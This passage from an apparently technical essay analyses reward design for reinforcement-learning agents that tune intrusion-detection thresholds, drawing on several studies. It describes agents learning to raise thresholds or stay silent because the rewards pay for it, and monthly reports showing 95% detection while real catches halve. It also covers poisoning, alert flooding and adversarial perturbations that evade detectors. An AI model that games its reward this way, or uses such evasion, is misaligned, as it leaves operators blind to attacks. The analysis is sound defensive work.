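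### When never alerting earns more

The following figures are arithmetic on the published reward values, not results that Gu and colleagues report. Take the detector from the opening example, with a detection rate of 95%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a prevalence of 0.1%. Its average reward per observation is

0.001 · (0.95·14 − 0.05·15) + 0.999 · (0.99·12 − 0.01·3) = 11.851

A detector that never raises an alert earns

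0.001 · (−15) + 0.999 · 12 = 11.973

The silent detector earns more, although it misses every attack. Over a million flows, the working detector gains 27,550 points from its 950 hits and loses 149,850 from its 9,990 false alarms. The two detectors break even when

p / (1 − p) = (0.01 · 15) / (0.95 · 29)

which gives a prevalence of about 0.54%. Below that, silence earns more.

The designer would not see the problem by looking at total reward. A perfect detector would earn 12.002. The working detector earns 98.7% of that, and the silent one earns 99.8%.

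A tuning agent has more options than these two. With the score distributions from the previous section, the same four reward values favour a different threshold at each prevalence:

| Prevalence | Threshold with the highest reward | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 0.68 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.72 | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.76 | 13.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.81 | 30.9% |

The detector and the kind of attack are the same in every row. An agent that lets 31% of very rare attacks through has learned correctly if the designer set the penalty for a miss at about twice the penalty for a false alarm.

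The prevalence of 8.7% comes from the dataset that Gu and colleagues used, in which attacks fill at most 33 hours in 16 days. At that prevalence, the reward favours a detector that catches nearly every attack. But the attacks were aimed at ten devices, and the agent keeps separate thresholds for different types of device. If the attacks were spread evenly and each device had its own stream of time slots, the prevalence in each stream would be 0.87%, not far above the break-even point. The paper also mentions 30 one-day capture files. Over 30 days, the prevalence in each stream would be 0.46%, and the example detector would earn less reward than one that never raises an alert.

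The problem affects agents that keep learning on the live network more than frozen ones. A policy that learned a threshold of 0.68 at high prevalence and was then frozen would still catch 98% of attacks at a prevalence of 0.1%. It would raise about 2,550 false alarms per million flows and receive a lower reward than if it never raised an alarm, but many operators would be happy with it. An agent that kept learning would raise the threshold towards 0.76 and miss 13% of attacks.

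The reported gain of 54.7% over static thresholds is hard to interpret because a percentage of total reward depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Adding 100 points to every outcome would shrink the gain to a few percent without changing any decision. The size of the gain also suggests a weak baseline. A perfect detector earns 12 + 2p per time slot, or 12.17 at a prevalence of 8.7%. If the agent earned 54.7% more than the static thresholds, the thresholds earned at most 7.87, which is less than the 12 − 27p, or 9.65, earned by never alerting.

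The static thresholds score higher than never raising an alert only if attacks filled more than 15% of the test day, about 3.6 hours. The 54.7% is an average over four devices, so the argument applies to at least one of them, provided the reported utility is the sum of these rewards.

### Weights that change what the agent can learn

The ADT agent, which sets its threshold to 0 or 1, has a reward with two adjustable weights:

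r = α · (n_TP − n_FP − n_FN) + β · n_TN

The symbols n_TP, n_FP, n_FN and n_TN stand for the numbers of hits, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms in the last few windows (two in the main experiments). The weights α and β are at least 0 and add up to 1. Yang and colleagues introduced them because a plain +1 for every correct decision and −1 for every error can't adapt to different users' needs.

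Detecting an intrusion instead of missing it raises the reward by 2α, and sounding a false alarm instead of correctly staying silent lowers it by α + β, which is always 1. A miss therefore counts as much as 2α false alarms, or at most two. An operator who considers a missed intrusion a hundred times worse than a false alarm can't express that with these weights.

Yang and colleagues tested five pairs of weights on SWaT, the recording from a water treatment testbed. They also varied how often the agent could change its action during training. The exchange rates in the table follow from the formula:

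| α, β | False alarms per miss | F1, action every 10 steps | F1, every 50 steps | F1, every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.999 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.875 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.887 | 0.051 | 0.060 |

With weights of 0 and 1, the agent is rewarded only for raising no alert when there is no attack. During an attack, it receives 0 whether or not it alerts, so a perfect detector and one that never alerts receive the same total. The reward therefore doesn't favor either one, which would explain why the F1 is 0.887 in one column and about 0.05 in the others.

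The collapse with weights of 1 and 0 is harder to explain. The exchange rate is almost the same as with 0.9 and 0.1, so it can't account for the drop in F1 from 0.999 to 0.455. The agent may learn more slowly when it gets no positive reward for correctly raising no alert, because about 88% of SWaT's windows are normal. Training may also simply have failed, which the comparison can't rule out because it gives one F1 per setting and no spread over repeated runs. The two low scores agree to five decimal places, so both agents probably ended up with the same policy.

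A designer can calculate from the reward formula which policy should earn the most, but has to train the agent several times to find out whether it reliably learns that policy.

### One agent trained with four rewards

In *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026) trained the same neural network with four different rewards. Instead of tuning a threshold, their agent reads a summary of five minutes of traffic and either flags the window for containment or allows it. The system then ranks the flagged windows by anomaly score, and a language model analyses the highest-ranked ones before a human analyst decides what to do.

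Mode A penalises misses more than false alarms. Mode B does the opposite and also gives a large reward for correctly raising no alarm. Mode C lies between them, and mode D adds random noise to a reward similar to C's. The paper describes the modes only in words, so the exact relative weights of these outcomes are unknown.

| Mode | Simulated traffic: detection rate | Simulated traffic: precision | Boss of the SOC: detection rate | Boss of the SOC: precision |
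|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 0.636 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.85 (from the F1) |
| C | 0.998 | 0.645 | 0.744 | 0.830 |
| D | 0.696 | 0.926 | about 0.82 | about 0.82 |

The simulated traffic consists of 300,000 records from a small testbed where one machine scanned a Windows computer and flooded it with packets. The researchers also used about 12,000 records from Boss of the SOC, a public dataset from Splunk, which makes software for searching security logs.

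On the simulated traffic, modes A and B behave as intended. For every 1,000 attack windows, the agent trained in mode A detects 998 and raises about 571 false alarms, while the agent trained in mode B detects 495 and raises about 12. Choosing B over A means missing 503 more attack windows to avoid 559 false alarms, which makes sense only if a miss is less than about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Few security teams would accept that trade-off if it were explained to them this way.

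The results on the public data don't follow the same pattern. Mode B, designed to avoid false alarms, has the highest detection rate of the four. If C and D have the same underlying values, the same policy is best in both, because noise that averages zero doesn't change any policy's expected reward. Yet on the simulated traffic, the detection rate is 0.998 in one and 0.696 in the other. Training may produce differences of that size, and it may also explain some of the gap between A and B.

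The simulation was also an easy test, because all the attacks came from one address and the agent's state includes encoded source addresses, so the agent may have learned to recognize that address rather than the attacks themselves.

Sahay and colleagues also compare the modes by average decision cost, and find C and D the most efficient at about −0.79, compared with −0.53 for A and −0.25 for B. But they define the cost as the negative of the reward, and each mode has its own reward. Doubling every value in mode A would double its cost figure without changing any decisions. A fair comparison would score all four policies with the same table of costs.

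### Rewards that a higher threshold can satisfy

The rewards so far all require someone to know about missed attacks. Nobody does on a live network, so a designer may be tempted to use a proxy that the ticketing system records and that seems to correlate with good detection. Suppose a million flows pass each hour, as in the earlier example, and the analysts can close 800 alerts an hour.

| Measure | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 |
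|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | 2,319 | 766 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 42% | 96% |
| Real alerts minus false alarms | −379 | 702 |
| Unopened alerts after eight hours | about 12,150 | 0 |
| Attacks missed per hour (not recorded) | 30 | 266 |

An agent rewarded on any of the recorded measures would prefer a threshold of 0.80 to one of 0.70. If it loses a point for each alert, its best policy is never to raise one. If its reward is the share of closed alerts that were real, it does best by raising only a few that are almost certain to be real.

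A reward of +1 for each alert that analysts confirm and −1 for each that they close as false is better. It has no term for misses, but a missed attack still earns the agent 0 instead of +1. A miss therefore counts as much as a false alarm, and the best threshold in the example is about 0.78, where the detector misses 19% of attacks. That may still be too many, but at least the agent has a reason to raise alerts. The reward also depends on careful analysts, because an analyst who mistakes an attack for a false alarm turns a +1 into a −1.

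Faster triage is the easiest of these proxies to defend, because an alert that nobody opens is of little use. At a threshold of 0.70, the analysts can open only about a third of the alerts. If they open them in random order, they find about 335 attacks an hour. At 0.80, they open every alert and find 734. Raising the threshold then helps the analysts find more attacks, even though the detector misses more. The advantage disappears if they open the highest-scoring alerts first, because they would then see nearly the same alerts at either threshold. Sorting the queue does less harm than missing attacks, so it's worth doing before anyone rewards an agent for speed.

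In the results of Sahay and colleagues, the reduction in traffic sent to the language model is such a proxy. On the simulated traffic, all four modes reduced it by about 63% to 65%, while their detection rates ranged from 0.495 to 0.998. Rewarding only the reduction would have given no reason to prefer the agent that found almost every attack over the one that missed about half.

The agent's preferences also depend on whether the reward counts flows or incidents. If the agent earns a point for each malicious flow, a noisy scan with 900 flows is worth 900 points, and an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password is worth one. The agent would miss the intruder to catch the scan, even though the scan may be harmless. Rewarding the agent once per incident removes this bias, but someone has to decide which alerts belong to the same incident.

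Penalties that arrive late can lose most of their effect. Gu and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.8, so a penalty of 15 that arrives 20 periods after a decision lowers the value of that decision by only 0.17. If an operator discovers an intrusion that late, the system should assign the penalty to the decision that let the attack through, as described earlier for delayed labels. Adding it to the current period's reward would barely affect the value of the old decision and would wrongly penalise the current threshold.

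### A NATO design without a term for misses

Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, report on a NATO workshop that produced a deliberately simple agent as an illustration. It manages honeypots, decoy servers that draw attackers away from the real ones, on a cloud platform. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, reprint the design. Its reward is

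R = w₁ · (attacks on honeypots / detected attacks on real servers) + w₂ · (resources freed / total resources) + w₃ · (justified calls for help / false calls for help)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights.

This reward doesn't count misses, and a miss can increase it, because the number of attacks on real servers includes only those that an intrusion detection system detected. With 30 attacks on honeypots and 10 detected attacks on real servers, the first fraction is 3. If the system had missed five of those ten, the fraction would be 6.

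The last fraction has a similar flaw. An agent that makes 20 justified calls for help and 5 false ones scores 4. An agent that makes 6 justified calls and 1 false one scores 6, although it reported 14 fewer attacks.

The agent can't exploit the first flaw directly, because it has no control over detection thresholds. It can start and stop servers, plant dummy files, quarantine files and call for help. But if a later version could also tune the detector, it could double the first term by raising the threshold until half of the attacks on real servers went undetected.

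The architecture report contains another example of the same problem. Experts would rate each observation by how strongly it indicates enemy activity, and the sum of these ratings would lower the estimate of how good the agent's situation is. An agent that observed less would therefore score better. Kott and colleagues call this method illustrative and not really workable, and they present the honeypot agent as a proof of concept. Neither is evidence of how a finished military system would behave.

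### Putting the misses back

The most direct repair is to base the reward values on the actual consequences of errors and the prevalence of attacks in live traffic. If an analyst needs five minutes to close a false alarm and a missed attack causes about 15 hours of extra work, a miss should count as roughly 180 false alarms, not two. At a prevalence of 0.1%, counting a miss as 184 false alarms makes 0.68 the best threshold in the example, the same as at a prevalence of 8.7% with the reward values of Gu and colleagues.

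A designer who trains on an archive where attacks are more common than on the live network also has to correct the rewards. If the prevalence is 8.7% in the archive and 0.1% on the live network, the designer multiplies the rewards for hits and misses by 0.001/0.087, and those for false alarms and for correctly raising no alert by 0.999/0.913. Each attack then counts about 95 times less than before, relative to benign traffic. If the resulting policy hardly ever raises an alert, the designer learns before deployment that the penalty for a miss was too low.

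The weak point is the live prevalence of attacks, which nobody knows exactly because it includes attacks the detector missed. In the table of best thresholds, the miss rate falls from 13.0% to 5.2% if prevalence is overestimated tenfold and rises to 30.9% if it is underestimated tenfold.

Large penalties for rare events also make learning erratic. When 0.1% of flows are attacks, more than a third of random batches of 1,000 flows contain no attack, and in those batches the agent earns the maximum reward by raising no alerts. Training needs either much larger batches or an archive with extra attacks, combined with the correction above.

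The operator can count misses by injecting known attacks. If the security team replays 100 recorded attacks an hour, the detector in the example misses about 3 at a threshold of 0.70 and 27 at 0.80, so the extra misses at the higher threshold lower the reward within the hour. The test plan for the NATO agent has a similar advantage, because its designers would generate all the ordinary traffic themselves and could treat everything else as an attack.

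But the agent learns to catch the attacks that the team injects. If the team replays only the attack with a mean score of 0.85, the agent might settle on a threshold of 0.76 and miss 13% of those attacks. At that threshold, the detector misses 91.5% of the stealthier attack with a mean score of 0.65, and the reward doesn't reflect those misses. If the team always injects attacks at the same time, the agent could also use the hour as a shortcut, so the team should vary the time and source of the injections and keep them out of the alert counts that the agent observes.

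Injecting attacks also makes them more prevalent in the data. If the team injects 10,000 attacks into a million flows and the agent earns the full reward for each, it will behave as if attacks were about eleven times as common as they are. The team can avoid this by weighting the injected attacks so that together they count as much as the estimated number of real ones.

A detection floor is a condition that the threshold must meet regardless of what the agent would earn by breaking it. The operator might require the detector to catch about 95% of a fixed set of recorded attacks, which in the example caps the threshold at 0.72. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an agent with the rewards of Gu and colleagues would choose 0.76. Lowering the threshold to meet the floor catches 78 more attacks per million flows but raises 527 more false alarms. Only 13% of the extra alerts are real, far below the 34% needed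 to increase the agent's reward, so the operator has in effect overridden the reward's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

The team should apply the detection floor first, because it needs no estimate of prevalence, and then use the cost-based reward to choose among the thresholds that meet it. But the floor has to be realistic. Catching 95% of the stealthier attack would require a threshold of about 0.52 and produce about 118,000 false alarms per million flows, so the team needs a better detector or another feature for that attack.

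The floor can also show that the agent is unnecessary. If the logged threshold is 0.72 almost every hour, the reward keeps pushing the agent against the ceiling, and a fixed threshold of 0.72 would do the same job.

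## What happens when traffic drifts or an attacker adapts to the agent?

A fixed threshold can replace the agent only while traffic and attacks stay the same. When they drift, the threshold has to move, and whether to raise or lower it depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of drift

Benign traffic can change, for example when a company installs new backup software. Attacks can change when intruders use new tools or slow down to look ordinary. The prevalence of attacks can also change while both kinds of traffic look the same. The table uses the score distributions from the earlier examples, with 1,000 attacks per million flows and an operator who considers one missed attack as bad as 184 false alarms.

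| What changes | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 |
| Benign traffic scores 0.05 higher | 0.70 |
| Attacks score 0.10 lower | 0.63 |
| Attacks become ten times as common | 0.64 |
| Attacks become ten times rarer | 0.72 |

In the second row, the threshold should rise, but by less than the benign scores did. Keeping the false-alarm rate constant would move the threshold to 0.73, where the detector misses 6.7% of attacks, compared with 3.0% at 0.70. When attacks score lower, the threshold should usually fall. But if a new attack scores exactly like ordinary traffic, the threshold should stay the same, because lowering it would raise the false-alarm rate as much as the detection rate.

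Two of these changes can be indistinguishable to an agent that observes only counts. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the number of confirmed attacks falls from 970 to 266 per million flows. The total number of attacks may have fallen from 1,000 to 274, in which case 0.70 is the best threshold and the detector misses 8 attacks. Or there may still be 1,000 attacks, but their mean score has dropped from 0.85 to 0.65. The detector then misses 734, and the best threshold is 0.59. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases.

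The agent's state should include the average score of confirmed attacks, which is 0.86 if attacks have become rarer and 0.75 if they have become stealthier. However, this average is available only after analysts give their verdicts, and it provides no information about attacks that score far below the threshold.

A sudden rise in alerts is easier to interpret if the agent's input also includes the median score of all flows. If benign traffic scores 0.05 higher, the number of alerts at a threshold of 0.70 rises from about 2,300 to 7,200. Six times as many attacks would have the same effect. The best threshold is 0.70 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. The median moves only in the first case, so the agent can distinguish the two immediately.

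### How a threshold can keep rising

The threshold determines which flows raise alerts, analysts label those flows, and the labels train the next policy. Suppose an operator retrains the policy every month to set the threshold as high as possible while still catching 95% of known attacks. The known attacks are the ones that raised alerts the month before, so the 95% target doesn't count attacks that the previous threshold missed.

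1. The detector starts at 0.70 and catches 970 of 1,000 attacks. Analysts confirm those, and the other 30 leave no record.
2. The new policy may miss 5% of the 970. It raises the threshold to 0.74 and catches 921.
3. The next month's archive contains only those 921 attacks. The policy may miss 5% of them, so it moves to 0.76 and catches 875.
4. After twelve rounds, the threshold is about 0.85 and the detector catches 524 attacks. Every monthly report has given a detection rate of 95%.

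This hypothetical calculation assumes that the operator discards older labels. The detection floor from the previous section would have stopped the threshold at 0.72, because the floor is checked against recorded attacks that stay in the test set when the threshold rises.

A temporary threshold increase can also become permanent. Say the agent raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 during a week of heavy backups. About 1,550 flows per million then score between the two values and raise no alert. In the earlier example, 236 of them are attacks. If the archive labels every flow without an alert as benign, the next policy learns that returning to 0.70 would add 1,550 false alarms per million flows and catch no attacks.

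*STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) provides the nearest experimental evidence, from a classifier that screens alerts before analysts see them. Its threshold stays fixed, but updates change the scores. When the scores shift, the system requests labels for a small batch of recent events and trains on them. Half of the batch comes from events close to the threshold and half from those with the highest scores. In one test where the classifier wasn't given the identifier of the rule behind each alert, the updated version raised 234 false alarms, compared with 856 for one that was never updated. But it also caught only about 845 important alerts instead of 1,621, so an operator who saw only the shorter queue would have wrongly thought the updates were working.

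When the identifier was included, updating instead increased both detections and false alarms. The experiment therefore shows that selective labels can make a detector raise fewer alerts, not that they always do.

### Frozen, retrained or always learning

A frozen policy always makes the same choice for the same input, so its test results remain valid as long as the traffic stays similar to the test traffic. Periodic retraining adapts more slowly than continuous learning, but people can test each new version before using it. An agent that learns continuously can adapt within hours, but its policy may have changed since it was last tested, and anyone who can send traffic to the network can influence what it learns.

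Frozen policies can cope well with changes in how common attacks are. Rushendra, Ramli and Purnamasari (2026), in *Stability-Aware Evaluation of a CNN–LSTM–DQN Intrusion Detection System*, applied a frozen labelling agent to four later stretches of traffic, each with 674,282 flows and between 47 and 337 attacks. The detection rate stayed between 89% and 92%, and the number of false alarms between 640 and 682. But precision was 6% in the stretch with the fewest attacks and 31% in the one with the most. An agent rewarded for precision would have seemed to perform about five times better in the stretch with the most attacks, though it recognised attacks about equally well in both.

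In the same paper's test with synthetic drift, false alarms rose to about 137,600 per million flows, more than a hundred times as many. The paper describes the drift only as controlled window configurations, so the cause of the increase is unclear. Some of its other figures are inconsistent, and the results are best read as an illustration.

Ndichu and Ozawa compared several ways of updating on a stream of 845,380 alerts. The dataset marks 16,077 of them as important, which doesn't necessarily mean they were confirmed attacks.

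| Method | Important alerts caught | Caught by the frozen model but now missed | False alarms | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5,805 | – | 1,400 | 0 |
| Updated every 10,000 events, random labels | 7,187 | 835 | 3,035 | 2,000 |
| Updated when scores shift, selected labels | 6,477 | 2,328 | 3,517 | 2,000 |
| Updated when scores shift, random labels | 11,291 | 1,011 | 8,360 | 2,000 |
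| Selected labels, with a check on past data before each update | 5,805 | 0 | 1,400 | 3,550 |

Scheduled updates with random labels did better than triggered updates with selected labels in every column except the number of labels, which was equal. Random labels include low-scoring events, where the frozen model's misses are. But the methods also differ in when they update, so the choice of labels may not explain the whole gap. On another stream, the scheduled updates used 2,000 labels and changed no decisions.

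The third column shows the main risk of updating. With triggered updates and selected labels, total detections rose by 672, but the system missed 40% of what the frozen model had caught. Its detection rate fell from 52% to 47% on alerts from rules seen in training and rose from 18% to 32% on alerts from new rules. Each update trained only on the newest batch of labels, which may be why the system got worse on the older rules. The check on past data prevented all losses by rejecting all 71 proposed updates, so the operator obtained 3,550 labels but kept the original model.

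The experiment supplied correct labels immediately, which no team of analysts can do. In a repeat on the full dataset of 8.45 million alerts, triggered updating again caught more important alerts, lost some earlier detections and raised far more false alarms.

A drift detector can trigger retraining, but a change in scores doesn't prove that the relation between traffic and attacks has changed. Ndichu and Ozawa point out that an accepted update can itself shift the scores and set off the next drift alarm.

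Rare drift also creates a base-rate problem. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a system that asks analysts to label only the samples it flags as drifted. In the test where few samples had drifted, its average recall across the drifted and unchanged groups was 84%, but its average precision was 50%. If both averages weight the two groups equally, as is usual, the published figures imply that the system flagged about 19% of all samples and only about one in 700 of those had drifted.

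### Trying thresholds on a live detector

An agent that keeps learning after deployment has to explore by occasionally trying other actions. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a live detector it means running with a threshold that is probably worse than the current one.

Suppose an agent normally uses a threshold of 0.70 but explores in 5% of hours by picking at random from 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Over a 30-day month with a million flows an hour, it spends about 12 exploration hours at each threshold. The hours at 0.60 add about 257,000 false alarms, and the hours at 0.80 add about 2,800 missed attacks.

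Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 lets analysts find attacks that the detector would otherwise have missed. Raising it to 0.80 is dangerous, and it is also misleading because the agent sees only a shorter queue with a higher share of real alerts.

Most of this exploration is also unnecessary, because the operator can already work out the number of alerts at any threshold. The operator still needs labels for flows below the current threshold, and can get them by sending analysts a random 1% of flows that score between 0.60 and 0.70. That adds about 214 cases an hour and finds an attack every three or four hours. The yield per case is the same as for the extra alerts at a threshold of 0.60, but analysts don't get 21,000 of them in an hour.

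An agent's regret is the difference between what it achieves while learning and what the best policy would have achieved from the start. Yun and colleagues prove a near-optimal bound on regret for their patching agent. A similar bound for a tuning agent would be less useful in practice, because the operator can't calculate losses from attacks that nobody has found.

### Attackers who influence what the agent learns

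A detector that keeps updating its model of normal traffic trains partly on data from attackers. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds data that the detector accepts as normal, gradually shifting the model until it also classifies an attack as normal.

Researchers studied this long before they applied deep reinforcement learning to intrusion detection. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested poisoning and developed a defence for a detector that describes normal network traffic by its main patterns of variation. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived limits on what an attacker can achieve. Their detector represents normal traffic by the average c of past observations and raises an alert if a new one is further away than a radius r. For a detector that remembers everything, each new observation x changes the average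 to

c′ = (1 − 1/n) · c + (1/n) · x

where n is the number of observations so far. Since n keeps growing, each one counts for less, and the amount of data an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move. If the detector remembers only a fixed number of observations, n stays constant and the amount grows only linearly. Starting with 10,000 observations, moving the average by five times the radius would take about 1.5 million accepted observations in the first case and 50,000 in the second.

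Fast adaptation makes poisoning easier, but a detector that never discards old data can't follow legitimate changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov found that capping either the share of training traffic that an attacker can supply or the false-alarm rate limits the damage to a detector with short memory. The false-alarm cap works because a model that has moved towards an attack starts to flag ordinary traffic. Suitable caps put a strict limit on how far an attacker can move the detector's average, and experiments with real web traffic confirmed the calculated bounds. Ten years later, *Can’t Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined how well autoencoders that train while monitoring industrial control systems resist poisoning.

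The cap on false alarms works for a tuning agent only if the agent stops learning when the cap is exceeded. If the agent raises the threshold instead, an attacker can exploit the cap by flooding the system with harmless traffic that triggers alerts. Kloft and Laskov mention flooding as a way to make operators switch a detector off. If an agent is rewarded for a short alert queue, flooding could have a similar effect without an operator's involvement, because the agent would raise the threshold to its maximum.

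The operator can make flooding less effective without identifying the attacker. Grouping alerts from the same source before counting them helps, as do tight limits on threshold increases and a reference set of benign traffic that live data can't change without review.

### One small change for every flow

Attackers can also mislead a frozen policy by altering its inputs. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an agent that labels flows as benign or malicious. It used a universal perturbation, which is a single set of small changes, computed in advance, that makes a model misjudge many different inputs.

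The target was a deep Q-network with 76 input features, trained on part of the CICIDS2018 dataset. The researchers trained ten agents and attacked the one with accuracy closest to the median, 99.78%. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the network. They allowed direct changes to only five features, recalculated eight others that depend on them, and left the rest unchanged. No direct change could exceed 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

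The strongest version made the agent miss about 90% of attacks when changes of up to 0.03 were allowed, and overall accuracy fell to about 65%. Two standard methods that calculate a separate change for every flow made it miss about 40%. With changes of at most 0.01, all of these methods made the agent miss roughly 20% of attacks. The restrictions on features reduced the effect of one standard method by more than half.

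A change of 0.03 can be large in real units. Zhang and colleagues used min-max scaling, so if the largest flow had a million bytes, 0.03 would be 30,000 bytes, six times the size of a 5,000-byte flow. They also changed recorded features, not live traffic, and an attack has to keep working after such a change. They tested no defences, so their results don't show which ones would help.

The 90% figure doesn't apply to tuning agents. A labelling agent judges each flow separately, so an attacker can fool it with a single misleading flow. A tuning agent uses summaries such as alert counts and average scores, which one flow barely changes. An attacker would need to influence much more traffic, and could at most get the agent to raise the threshold to its upper limit. But they could still attack the detector directly by lowering a malicious flow's anomaly score, and a tuning agent can't prevent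 that.

### Replanning from a model

A system can adapt to changes by updating a model of the network and calculating new decisions from it, instead of relearning a policy each time. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for recovering from intrusions in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*. In their main example, several copies of a service run behind a public gateway. An attacker may have taken over some of them, and the defender sees only the number of security alerts from each. At every step, the policy decides which copies to restart, with a penalty for leaving a compromised copy running or restarting a healthy one.

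The first of the method's three parts estimates a belief, which is the probability of each possible combination of healthy and compromised copies. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the true state, uses the model to advance each one, and favours those that fit the latest alerts.

The second part calculates a base policy in advance. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the method replaces them with a limited number of representative ones, which is called aggregation. With eight copies, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible states. In the coarse version used for the testbed, each representative belief either puts all the probability on one state or splits it equally between two. That gives 256 + 32,640 = 32,896 beliefs, few enough for a computer to find the best action for each. For larger systems, the method can first group similar states, for example by recording only whether any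 machine in a part of the network is compromised.

The third part, rollout, happens while the system is running. Before each decision, the computer simulates what would follow from each available action u and chooses the one with the lowest

expected value of [cost now + α · estimated cost from the next belief onward]

The estimate comes from simulating the base policy for a number of steps with discount factor α. If the alert distribution changes, the operator updates the model for the next simulations without recalculating the base policy.

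Hammar and colleagues prove that the error in the approximate optimal cost is at most ε / (1 − α), where ε is the largest difference in true optimal cost between beliefs that share a representative. If that difference is 1 and α is 0.9, the error is at most 10. If states aren't grouped, the error goes to zero as the representative beliefs become more closely spaced. They also show that rollout never does worse than the base policy if the estimate of the base policy's cost is exact, but in practice a limited number of simulations gives only an approximate estimate. All three results concern costs in the model, so they don't guarantee good decisions on a network that the model describes badly.

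The researchers tested the method on eight virtual machines under real attacks. To build the model, they recorded alerts over 24,386 steps of 30 seconds, about eight and a half days. In one test, they started background processes after 200 steps, which changed the number of alerts while the attacks stayed the same. Lower costs are better, and the figures in brackets are standard deviations over five evaluations.

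| Method | Cost without a change | Cost with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, longest simulations | 20.12 (0.45) | 20.92 (0.48) |
| PPO | 19.71 (9.32) | 49.71 (13.67) |
| Base policy without rollout | 106.00 (0.32) | 114.48 (0.32) |
| Restart every fifth step | 168.09 (0.22) | 168.09 (0.22) |

PPO did equally well on the stable system, though its results varied much more. After the change, it restarted machines far more often, as one would expect if it had learned to treat extra alerts as signs of an attack. Rollout adapted in 19 seconds, while PPO took more than 30 minutes. But the 19 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the change and update the model, which could be much longer if the operator has to measure a new alert distribution.

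In CAGE-2, a simulated network that researchers use to compare defensive agents, decoy services stopped fooling the attacker. After this change, rollout had an average cost of 37.89, close to the 38.71 of a planning method designed for that benchmark. PPO's cost was above 320, but PPO had also done badly before the change, so the gap is weak evidence about adaptation.

A designer could use the same approach to choose thresholds instead of restarts, but the model would then need the miss rate at each threshold, which can come only from recorded or simulated attacks. The method also assumes that the attacker's strategy stays fixed until somebody updates the model. Hammar and colleagues leave the case of attackers who respond to the policy to future work. An attacker who becomes stealthier produces fewer alerts, so the operator may see no reason to update the model.

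The operator can still plan for more than one attacker. Take the two attacks from earlier, with mean scores of 0.85 and 0.65, and again count a miss as 184 false alarms. Per million flows, the costs are:

| Threshold | Cost if attacks average 0.85 | Cost if attacks average 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 5,600 | 121,400 |
| 0.59 | 28,800 | 70,400 |

The lower threshold is the better of the two if the operator thinks there is more than about a 31% chance that attackers have switched to the stealthier method. That probability is a judgement, and a small number of confirmed attacks is not evidence against the switch.

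## What evidence is there that learned security policies behave as intended?

Most of the evidence comes from agents that restore, isolate or block machines in a cyber gym, a simulated network built for training and scoring defensive agents. A gym records everything the attacker does, so researchers, unlike the operator of a live network, can check whether an agent that earned a high reward also protected the network.

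The findings about learning apply to tuning agents better than the scores do. A tuning agent may use the same algorithms, such as PPO or a deep Q-network, and can have the same problems with failed training runs and badly chosen rewards. But restoring a machine removes the attacker from it, whereas lowering a threshold only produces alerts for somebody to investigate, so a number of compromised machines can't be converted into a number of missed attacks.

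### Five rewards and one common score

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained otherwise identical agents with different rewards. Their simpler training environment, Yawning Titan, simulates machines (nodes) connected in a chain. The attacker enters at a fixed node and spreads from there. At each step it has a 90% chance of attacking, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in some experiments can also place a decoy.

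| Reward | What the agent receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised node, −0.5 for restoring a node, −0.25 for placing a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing |

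A sparse reward is zero in most situations, while a dense one responds to almost every change in the network. Most gyms use dense rewards because frequent feedback tends to speed up learning. The designer then has to assign a reward or penalty to every action and outcome. In the complex version above, restoring two nodes carries the same penalty as leaving one compromised for a step.

Rewards on different scales can't be compared directly, so Bates and colleagues scored all agents by counting compromised nodes:

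score(t) = max(compromised nodes during step t, compromised nodes at its end)

They call this the ground-truth score. If three nodes are compromised during a step and the defender restores one before it ends, an ordinary evaluation records two and the ground-truth score records three. The difference is largest when the attacker moves first in every step, as is standard in both gyms, because the defender can then repair new damage before the reward is calculated. Bates and colleagues also tested the opposite order and a random one, in which the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row.

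Evaluations of tuning agents can have the same blind spot. Suppose an agent spends the first 50 minutes of each hour at a threshold of 0.80 and the last ten at 0.70, and an evaluator records the threshold only at the end of the hour. The log would show a constant 0.70. In the running example, with 1,000 attacks an hour, the detector would miss about 227 of them, not the 30 it would miss if the threshold had stayed at 0.70.

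The networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. For each combination of reward, size and turn order, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random starting points and tested each final policy in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The experiments, including preliminary work, took about 1,478 processor days.

### Why the sparse rewards usually did better

These are the results for PPO agents that could place decoys, averaged over all network sizes and turn orders:

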